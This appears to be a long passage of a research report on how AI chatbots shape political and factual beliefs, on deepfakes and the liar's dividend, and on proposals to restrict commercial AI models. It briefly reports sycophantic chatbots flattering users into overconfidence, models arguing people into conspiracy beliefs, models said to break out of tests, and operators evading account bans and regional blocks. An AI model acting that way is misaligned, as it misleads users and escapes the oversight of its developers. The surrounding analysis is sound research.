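*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested the political effects of sycophantic AI in three experiments with 3,285 Americans. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot. Some chatbots were instructed to validate the participant's view and others to question it, while a control group talked about cats and dogs.

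The flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones made them less so. If people on both sides of an issue talk to flattering chatbots, their attitudes should therefore move further apart. The gap between parties on questions of fact may not widen, though, because someone can become more certain about gun control without learning or forgetting any facts.

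In the third experiment, some chatbots offered facts and others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts caused most of the increase in extremity, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A company could therefore stop its chatbot from validating users without removing most of the political effect.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how a chatbot can make people overconfident without saying anything false. If it picks examples that fit what the user already thinks, even a perfectly logical user will become too confident, because they take the examples for a fair sample. In an experiment where people tried to work out the rule behind number sequences, those who used GPT with its default behaviour became more confident by 0.24 standard deviations. Party loyalty can't explain this increase, because the task wasn't political.

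Rathje and colleagues also found that people preferred the flattering chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This supports the claim that users won't compare their answers. They could easily ask a friend to try the same question on another chatbot, but people who think their own is neutral have little reason to.

The flattering chatbots in these experiments were following instructions to flatter, so the results don't show how much an unmodified chatbot would push people apart.

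### Conversations with unmodified chatbots

For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss policy proposals with one of six well-known models, while a control group discussed travel. Half of the 12 topics were political issues such as tax, voting and energy, and the other half concerned how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. They compared the results with those of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses the issues in small groups and questions competing experts.

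The deliberative polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale. After the chatbot conversations, the gap was practically unchanged (0.03 points wider). Participants' opinions became slightly more spread out, but not clearly more than the control group's. The six models had very similar effects on people's opinions, so it made little difference which company's chatbot someone talked to.

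Hewitt and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether ordinary chatbots drive the parties apart, and it suggests that a single conversation doesn't. It also suggests that chatbots don't replace whatever brings people together when they meet. However, they measured opinions about policy, not factual beliefs, and the chatbots had no stored memories of the participants.

Chatbots can reduce hostility between parties when researchers design them to. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans talked with chatbots that took the role of a fellow partisan or an opponent. Polarisation fell when the opponent agreed with them on an issue or the fellow partisan disagreed. When the fellow partisan disagreed, it fell partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. But if people prefer chatbots that agree with them, few will choose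 one that challenges them.

A more optimistic Financial Times analysis by Burn-Murdoch in March 2026 found that all the major chatbots steered conversations away from the most extreme positions and towards more moderate, expert-aligned ones, although Grok steered them towards the centre-right. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science. Even if the analysis is correct, it only shows what chatbots say, and people may ignore them.

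### Conspiracy theories

The strongest evidence that chatbots can bring people's factual beliefs closer together comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against it. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, a figure Timoneda also reports, and the effect was still there two months later. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so it doesn't seem to depend on a special trust in machines.

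A 20 per cent fall leaves most of the belief in place. If a group's average confidence in a theory is 80 out of 100, it drops to about 64. If another group's confidence is 20 and nobody in it talks to the chatbot, the gap between the groups shrinks from 60 points to 44.

The same technique can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a theory that participants were unsure about. GPT-4o raised belief about as much as it lowered it. The increase was much smaller when the model was instructed to use only accurate information, which suggests that truth gives an honest chatbot some advantage, but nothing forces operators to make their chatbots honest. Whether such conversations narrow or widen the gap between people's beliefs depends on the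 operator's instructions and on who talks to the chatbot.

### Chatbots as public fact-checkers

On X, users can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. The reply is public, so supporters and opponents of a claim can read the same answer and argue with it. These exchanges lack the privacy that the fragmentation argument assumes.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand analysed about 1.7 million of these requests to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, in *@Grok Is This True?* (2025). When both chatbots judged the same post, they agreed only a little more than half the time. In about one in seven cases, one chatbot called the post true and the other called it false. In a separate experiment, the chatbots' verdicts moved people's beliefs towards the correction. But when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently. People who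 see the same public answer can therefore still disagree about what is true.

Shared sources may do more to unify what people believe than a shared chatbot. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested chatbots designed to lean left or right, each limited to certain websites. Their accuracy depended partly on those websites, and requiring them to include a fact-checking source where possible helped them reach correct verdicts. People might therefore get the same facts from chatbots with different political styles, as long as the chatbots consult some of the same evidence.

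### When everyone gets the same answer

Homogenisation could also narrow the gap between groups. If millions of people rely on models that give a narrow range of answers, like the ten models in the test described earlier, they may increasingly repeat the same claims and examples. AI can influence people even when they only want help with writing. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes research in which AI writing suggestions nudged people's views even when they ignored the suggestions.

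Agreement of this kind isn't necessarily an improvement. Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) uses a simulation to show how a society could come to know less even though everyone acts sensibly. People in the simulation can learn from the full range of human knowledge or pay less to learn from AI, which mostly returns common views and omits rare ones. Each person weighs the saving against the value of what AI omits. Public knowledge then depends on what people have recently learned, so rare knowledge becomes harder to find, and people may underestimate how much they are missing.

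In the main version of Peterson's model, making AI 20 per cent cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, particularly that AI cuts off unusual knowledge, which is doubtful for a chatbot that can find an obscure paper on the web in seconds. But the simulation shows why a smaller gap between groups can be harmful, since everyone may be missing the same things.

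Fragmentation and homogenisation can also happen together. Timoneda's results look a little like this, as most systems gave near-identical answers on climate change but answers on abortion were very different. Yang and colleagues argue that the range of ideas narrows when people and AI systems learn from each other's output. They think this narrowing is already happening and may later lead to fragmentation.

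### The missing population data

No long-run population data show whether AI systems have widened or narrowed the gap in factual beliefs between groups. The audits measure what chatbots say, usually to invented users, and most of the experiments measure the effects of one conversation. The eight-week field experiment came closer to measuring long-run effects. People who had used a biased assistant still had a different impression of scientists' views on social media about two months later. But the experiment covered only one belief, and the researchers had made the assistant biased on purpose.

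Existing opinion surveys can't show by themselves whether AI systems divide or unify what people believe. If Democrats and Republicans disagree more about crime in 2027 than they did in 2022, chatbots might be responsible, but so might politicians, television or social media. Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't could also mislead, because the two groups probably differed to begin with.

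For now, the small number of people who rely on chatbots also limits the effect. Hagar cites a September 2026 survey in which 11 per cent of registered voters said they used chatbots for election information. In the invented crime example, personalised answers widened the gap by 25 points among people who asked a chatbot. If 11 per cent of each party's voters asked, and they were otherwise typical, the national gap would grow from 30 points to about 33. If half of each party's voters asked, it would grow to more than 42.

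An AI company could get much better evidence by randomly turning off political personalisation for some consenting users for a year, then asking them and a comparison group the same factual questions. It could also measure how many sources users from opposing parties had in common. Outside researchers can imitate parts of this experiment with their own assistants, but only the companies can run it with the chatbots and memories that people already use.

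## Trust in evidence once fakes are common

Fakes can reduce the number of facts a society agrees on, even when nobody is fooled by them. For example, a minister filmed taking a bribe benefits if voters assume that the genuine video is fake.

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the minister's gain the liar's dividend, the benefit of dismissing genuine evidence as fake. According to an essay from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, they reason that people find false denials more plausible as they learn how realistic deepfakes have become. If so, warning the public about fakes could help liars.

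### Politicians who call true scandals fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested this idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each experiment used real stories about four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most participants read a written report, but 3,467 of them watched a video. In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or claimed that the story was fake. (The researchers wrote these denials themselves and told participants so at the end.)

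Some denials stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, much like the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad's remark that "You can forge anything these days." Others blamed political opponents and appealed to the politician's supporters.

| Denial | Gain in support after a written report | After a video, February 2021 | After a video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can know what is true" | 0.17 standard deviations | None detected | None detected |
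| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.21 | None detected | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who read a written report without a denial said they would not support the politician. Either denial cut that share to between 32 and 34 per cent. The denials reduced opposition even among members of the other party.

Denials worked less well against video than against written reports, perhaps because people thought video was harder to fake. The wording of the denials may also explain part of the difference, since the politician only had to call a written report false but had to claim that a video was a deepfake. The one denial that worked against video came in the later experiment, when 8 per cent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 per cent. But that experiment also took place just after an election, when party loyalties may have been stronger. AI video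 has improved so much since 2022 that these results are poor evidence about whether a genuine video still protects the public from a false denial.

It is also unclear how much the dividend depends on fakes. In a separate experiment with 2,996 people, Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention fakes. The claim of misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It also did slightly better than the plain denial, but the difference of 0.06 could easily be due to chance. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes, and the experiment doesn't establish that they now gain more by doing so. (Plain denials may themselves work better than they used to, if people have become more doubtful in general.)

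A false denial did not reliably change what people believed had happened. When asked whether the politician "really said" the words, 44 per cent of participants who saw no denial believed so, compared with 35 or 36 per cent of those who saw one. Earlier experiments that asked a vaguer question found no clear change. Some participants may have supported the politician for reasons other than believing the denial, such as admiring someone who stands up to the press.

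A single false denial helped the politician but did not reduce trust in the media compared with staying silent. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain.

### When the audience rejects the evidence itself

A false denial can fail when people already distrust the person making it. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2026) studied Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician who falsely claimed in July 2023 that a damaging leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Of the 105 most-liked comments under Ardol's post on X, 91.4 per cent expressed distrust and 1.9 per cent accepted his claim. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate several people talking over one another. That argument was sensible in 2023 but would be much weaker now.

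Many people in Sudan doubted genuine footage of Hemedti, the leader of the paramilitary force fighting the country's army. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a false rumour that he was dead and that any video showing him alive was made with AI. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began. According to Mohamed, 47.4 per cent of them disbelieved the video or were unsure about it.

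Wishful thinking probably contributed, since a third of respondents in the wider survey said the news of his death made them happy. In this case, the doubt was spread by politicians and also by members of the public, some of whom may have sincerely believed the rumour.

Mohamed found a similar pattern with an actual fake, an AI-generated recording of the army's commander apparently plotting attacks on civilians. About 82 per cent of the most-liked comments expressed distrust of the post, but only a tenth of the reasons given concerned AI. Far more concerned the poster's motives. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended what the commander seemed to say. Those who doubted it were right mostly because of whose side they were on, which would not protect them from a fake that suited their own side. The most-liked comments are not a representative sample of Sudanese opinion,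 though, and may only show which side had more supporters on X.

### How well people recognise AI-made media

Researchers measuring how well people recognise fakes need to know how often people trust genuine material as well as how often they catch AI-made material. Someone who calls every picture fake will catch all the fakes but also reject every real photograph. For this reason, *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) used both kinds of image to test training.

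In early 2025, the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung gave thousands of its readers a quiz as part of an experiment reported in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026). Readers saw three pairs of news pictures, each containing one real photograph and one AI-generated image, and had to say whether AI had made the left picture, the right one, both or neither. On average they got 28 per cent right, barely better than the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Only about 2 per cent of readers got all three right.

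The newspaper wanted to show readers how difficult the task was, so the score may be lower than it would be for typical AI images. The score also doesn't show whether readers more often mistook AI images for real photographs or real photographs for fakes.

Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, ran an experiment with 365 Americans, some of whom watched a science video in which AI had replaced the presenter's face, voice or both. Flaws in the AI versions made the video less credible, although people learned roughly as much from it. However, the data are from 2023, and newer AI video has far fewer visible flaws.

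In two related experiments, the researchers added a faint double image to the genuine video without using AI, and this also made it less credible. Witnesses to a protest or an air strike often record blurred, shaky footage on their phones. If viewers continue to judge by picture quality as AI improves, they may believe a polished fake and reject rough but genuine footage.

### The Generative AI Paradox

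Ferrara's "Generative AI Paradox" is the prediction that, as AI content becomes common and hard to recognise, societies may rationally discount digital evidence altogether. Establishing the truth would then cost more, and people who could not afford to verify their evidence would lose the most.

More doubt could be rational when fakes become common, as an example with invented figures shows. If 100 genuine videos of politicians taking bribes and 10 fake ones circulate in a year, someone who can't tell them apart should give any one video a 91 per cent chance of being genuine (100 ÷ 110). If AI raises the number of fakes to 300, the chance falls to 25 per cent (100 ÷ 400), even though the genuine videos haven't changed.

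Now suppose a newspaper checks the same videos and publishes all the genuine ones but only a tenth of the fakes.

| Source of the video | Chance it is genuine with 10 fakes | Chance it is genuine with 300 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked post | 91% | 25% |
| Newspaper that checks | 99% | 77% |

A reasonable person should trust both sources less than before, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 8 percentage points to 52. Discounting all digital evidence would be rational only if nobody could check it better than the viewer, or if the viewer couldn't tell who checks well.

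Ferrara partly allows for this, since he predicts more checking as well as less belief. Two of his four testable predictions are that people will rely more on authenticated channels for important information and that institutions will spend more on verification. The other two are that corrections will take longer to reach people and that more public figures will falsely call evidence fake.

### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

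Campante and colleagues tested whether doubt about AI images drives readers away from a trusted newspaper or towards it. They randomly assigned 17,199 readers, 94 per cent of them subscribers, to take either a quiz on AI images or one about where news photographs had been taken. The second quiz used similar pictures but was much easier, with 88 per cent of answers correct.

In the 2025 working paper by Campante and colleagues, the AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered their overall trust in the sources the survey asked about by 0.1 standard deviations. Trust fell for all six sources (Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's public broadcasters, the tabloid Bild, X, Instagram and TikTok), as Ferrara's argument implies. But on a scale from 0 to 3, trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by only about 0.02 points from 2.91, while trust in X fell by 0.03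 points from 0.25.

Among the roughly 6,000 readers whose browsing the researchers could follow, those who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5 per cent more daily visits to the newspaper's website over the next three days than those who had taken the other quiz. The difference was no longer detectable after about five days. Five months later, about 3 per cent of subscribers in the AI group had cancelled, compared with about 4 per cent in the other group.

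Campante and colleagues explain this with a model similar to the newspaper example above. In the model, AI makes every source less reliable, but it does less damage to an outlet that can check what it publishes. Demand for that outlet can therefore rise even while people trust it less.

The experiment is strong evidence that doubt about AI images doesn't necessarily drive readers away, but it tested a favourable case. The participants already read a respected newspaper and gave it almost the highest possible rating. The extra visits came only from heavy readers. The newspaper ran the quiz and employs one of the researchers, so the quiz may have worked partly as an advertisement for its journalism. The experiment doesn't show what someone who trusts no news outlet would do.

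The change in attitudes may not have lasted either. A survey in February 2026 found no difference in concern or trust between the groups, though its sample was smaller and different. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025) is a larger registered trial with AI-generated videos and about 150,000 subscribers, but its registry entry gives no results.

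Reputation can protect good outlets only if readers can also notice when an outlet is careless. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. About as many people wanted the outlet's newsletter in both cases, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture had come from. A newspaper that used AI images carelessly might therefore keep its readers until somebody else exposed it.

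Together, the studies suggest that people respond to doubt by relying on sources with a reputation to lose, if they have any. Schiff and colleagues removed most signs of which outlet had reported each scandal, so participants had little besides the politician's word to weigh against the story. In Sudan, according to Mohamed, trust in the media is low and people often accuse fact-checkers of bias. Süddeutsche Zeitung's subscribers, by contrast, had a newspaper they already trusted. But the studies differ in many other ways, and none randomly varied whether people had a trusted source to turn to.

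### What surveys of trust can show

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 per cent worldwide, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Only 44 per cent of active users trust AI-generated news, so many evidently use a source without trusting it. They may find it convenient or check important claims elsewhere.

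Surveys also find widespread worry about fakes, but this worry began before realistic AI images were common. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which 89 per cent of Americans said they came across made-up news at least sometimes, and 90 per cent said altered images and video caused confusion. In their own experiments, which all predate ChatGPT, only 23 to 33 per cent of participants who saw no denial trusted the media. A high level of worry or distrust in 2026 is therefore not evidence that AI caused it.

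People's reports of how often they see fakes are also unreliable, since many can't recognise them. *Echoes of Doubt* cites research showing that people encounter misinformation less often than commonly assumed, although concern about it is relatively high. People who already distrust the news may call more genuine stories fake, so if distrust is linked to reporting many fakes, either could be causing the other.

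What people say about news may also be a poor guide to what they do. Campante and colleagues' survey found more worry, less trust and no change in how much readers said they would pay for news, yet cancellations fell. From the survey alone, they would probably have concluded that AI fakes were bad for the newspaper.

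## Restricting the commercial deployment of AI models

Some critics of AI companies want to counter influence operations by restricting the commercial deployment of the models that operators use. Commercial deployment means offering a model to customers or the public as a product or through a paid programming interface. Governments and companies can restrict it in several ways, some of which affect far more people than others.

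| Restriction | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | A regulator stops a company from releasing a model | A 2023 request to the US trade regulator to stop releases of GPT-4 |
| Approval before release | A model must pass an outside review first | The MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill |
| Staged release | A company releases weaker versions first, or starts with a few users | OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 |
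| Ban on a use | The model stays on sale, but the law forbids some uses | The EU's ban on manipulative techniques |
| Customer checks | The company verifies who its customers are | OpenAI's identity checks for developers who want some of its advanced models |
| Regional block | The company refuses users in certain countries | Anthropic's block on Iran |

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion, for fear that people would use it to write misleading news and impersonate others. It released intermediate versions in May and August, and the full version in November.

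*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, describes a study in which Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories the model wrote. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so holding back the full model made little difference to how convincing the text was. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

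The delay probably deserves little credit for that. Two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. The Harvard student who wrote fake comments on Idaho's Medicaid programme submitted them in October, before OpenAI released the full model, so the smaller versions were good enough for at least one kind of deception. GPT-2 often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, which probably deterred more propagandists than the delay did. However, the delay gave outside researchers time to study the model.

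In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to halt further commercial releases of GPT-4. It argued that the model was biased, deceptive and a risk to public safety. The complaint drew on a safety report in which OpenAI listed influence operations among GPT-4's risks and concluded that the model could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI that July but did not stop it from selling GPT-4.

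The Future of Life Institute published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in the same month. The signatories asked, "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" They wanted AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading companies carried on. The pause would have restricted development but left GPT-4 on sale.

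More recent appeals have focused on other dangers. The office of Rep. Whitesides, a California congressman, cites *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a narrower proposal in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023). He compared AI systems that pass as human to forged banknotes, and wanted severe penalties for making "counterfeit people" or passing them on. Such a ban fits influence operations better than a general halt because it targets false identities, but many operators work from countries that would not prosecute them. Dennett also wanted AI companies to mark their systems' output so that others could recognise it, and his ban would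 be hard to enforce without such marks.

### European rules and company thresholds

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5 applies to AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if all of the following are true:

- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision.
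- It leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

An operation that used AI personas to trick people into missing a voting deadline might meet these conditions, but most operations that AI companies have exposed probably would not. The French agency's false newsrooms deceived readers about who had written the articles, but a regulator would struggle to show that sites with so few readers had changed anyone's decisions or were likely to cause significant harm. The Act also covers operators outside the EU if people inside it use their systems' output, though European authorities have little power over an operator in Moscow or Tehran.

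The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, applies to models rather than to their uses. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four risks: harmful manipulation; cyberattacks; loss of control; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This definition fits influence operations well, including those aimed at a handful of diplomats. Signatories agree not to release a model unless they judge its risks acceptable, but each company decides what level of risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Meta refused.

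Google DeepMind added a similar threshold to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company's policy then requires a review of the safeguards before release.

From 2023 until April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* listed persuasion as one of four risks that could block a model's release. The revised framework covers only capabilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through measures including its rules against using ChatGPT for political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The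 old threshold had little effect, since OpenAI rated GPT-4o as only a medium persuasion risk and released it.

In experiments since then, leading models have been more persuasive than champion debaters, which may be a reason to put persuasion back on the list. A threshold would be hard to set, however, because most of the effect wore off within ten months, so a company could pass or fail the same model depending on when it measured the effect. The test also would not measure how many people would have such a conversation in ordinary life.

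### American bills

OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the American think tank CSIS. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that in 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing before powerful models could go on sale. President Trump took a milder approach in June 2026, signing an executive order that asked developers to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

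By early December 2026, Congress had three more ambitious proposals before it, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
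- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.
- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent assessors and set no binding federal safety standards.

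Whether any of these would affect influence operations depends on what counts as dangerous. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text its sponsors took to the U.S. House of Representatives in July, covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: helping someone develop or release a weapon (including a cyber weapon), carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

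Under this definition, an operation that used fake personas to swing a national election would not count, because nobody would have died and no property would have been lost. An operation that provoked a riot in which 60 people died would usually not count either, if human operators had directed the model. The July text covers theft by false pretences, so an AI agent that cheated people out of enough money might count. The bill's sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since revised it.

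California's and New York's laws on advanced AI also define catastrophic risk by death, serious injury or property damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. So does a draft bill that Anthropic pitched to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the danger was imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic had published nine cases of influence operations a month earlier, but evidently did not think they called for a power to block models. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model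 harder to stop.

The narrow definitions partly reflect what alarmed politicians. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change in the American debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also justifies the SAFE AI Act by pointing to models that break out of tests and hack other companies. Deaths and property damage are also easier to define in law than harm to public debate.

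The MONITOR and SAFE bills might cover persuasion if regulators included it in their standards. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that Congress had "failed on foreign interference online" as a reason not to let AI companies regulate themselves, but he did not propose a test for propaganda. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This liability seems poorly suited to influence operations, because a model that writes propaganda on request is doing what its user intended.

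Bans on particular uses can be more direct. After a fake recording of Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their January 2024 primary, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that automated calls with AI-generated voices are illegal without the recipient's consent. It fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, which it could do because he worked in the United States and used its phone network. The AI Scam Prevention Act, which the law firm Steptoe (2026) lists as introduced in the Senate, would prohibit using AI to impersonate a person with intent to defraud. It would probably not cover fake voters used only to change opinions.

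Broader bans on political fakes face constitutional problems in the United States. California prohibited people from distributing materially deceptive AI content about candidates near an election, but a federal judge struck the law down in August 2025 because it restricted protected speech.

### The argument for restriction

The case for restricting commercial models as a way to reduce influence operations needs four claims to be true:

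1. Operators rely on commercial models.
2. A restriction would keep operators from using them.
3. Operators could not replace them with something nearly as good.
4. The harm avoided would be worth more than the uses that everyone else lost.

There is good evidence that many operators use commercial models. Anthropic and OpenAI have documented dozens of cases, and notes that DC Weekly forgot to remove pointed to an OpenAI model. The evidence does not show what share of operations rely on commercial models. China's preference for open-weight models suggests the share may already be falling, at least among states.

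The operators also did not need the most powerful models. Anthropic found that the operators in its influence cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and that none used the more powerful Fable or Mythos models. An approval system for the next generation of models would not have affected any of the nine operations. The most powerful models may become more useful to operators later, for instance to run swarms, but older models could easily write the text that most of these operations wanted.

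### Keeping operators out

Regional blocks have failed to keep out determined operators. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, but staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions registered accounts with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, yet its 2026 reports describe operators from all three countries. These cases don't show how many people the blocks deterred, since someone who gives up leaves no account to investigate.

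Account bans have a similar weakness. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects the people behind that operation to try again. Stricter identity checks would make this harder, but operators could use somebody else's identity. In one of Anthropic's hacking cases, criminals stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks.

Some operators are real companies that could pass an identity check using their own details. The French network belonged to an advertising agency, and the Malaysian platform belonged to a technology company that sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator. Identity checks would still help investigators, who would know from the start which company was behind an account. They would also make selling influence operations riskier for firms, which could not blame an anonymous user if an operation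 were exposed.

A complete halt is harder to evade than a partial one, but if it covered only new releases, existing models would stay on sale. DC Weekly's operators produced propaganda with a model as old as GPT-3. A regulator would therefore have to withdraw products that people already use every day to deprive such operators of adequate models.

Approval requirements also bind only as far as the responsible agency has the capacity to enforce them, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out in commenting on a proposal for checks before release. The agency in that proposal, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every major release. Testing for propaganda would add to the workload, since evaluators would have to run experiments on people to measure how persuasive a model is, while they can test its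 hacking ability on computers.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

The third claim is the weakest, because Musser's cost model suggested that switching to an open-weight model would cost an operator less than a cent per post.

Open-weight models can also hold persuasive conversations. Even the small Llama 3.1 8B did well in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments when a trained scoring model chose its replies. Its 8 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it can run on a single powerful graphics card in a home computer. Operators would need more hardware to hold thousands of conversations at once, but a state or a marketing firm could easily rent it.

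Bills that apply only to the largest models would not cover one like this. The July text of the FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so training took roughly

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

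about 140 times below the threshold. Even the largest model in that family, with 405 billion parameters, falls below it, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

A government could also restrict open-weight models. The July text of the FRONTIER Act treats releasing a model's files as a change that can require a new risk assessment, though only for catastrophic risks. Such rules could slow the spread of future models, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded, and developers in other countries might keep publishing new ones. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which made the main model used in Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, publishes its models' files.

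Substitution is harder for more complicated work. For example, a weak open-weight model would probably have struggled to write the Malaysian platform's software for running fake accounts. Fake media for a breaking news event may also require the best image and video tools. But an operator only needs to build the software once, and can then use a cheaper model to write the posts.

Operators can also go back to copying articles, as DC Weekly did before it used AI, or pay human researchers, as the Russian operation in Latin America did. Without commercial models, they would have to do more work or accept less polished writing, but they would keep the methods that made them look credible.

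### Costs and lost evidence

A restriction can prevent only the harm that AI adds to influence operations. That added harm seems modest in the operations that companies have exposed, since most reached few real people. The benefit would be larger if Schroeder and colleagues are right about swarms. A halt would therefore be a precaution against a danger that nobody has yet measured, which can be sensible if it sacrifices little enough.

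Most people who use these models are not running influence operations, and a general halt would deprive them of help with translation, programming and other tasks. They would also lose some protection against false beliefs, since chatbots can correct misinformation. Customer checks would do much less harm, but they burden dissidents and journalists who have good reasons not to give a company their names.

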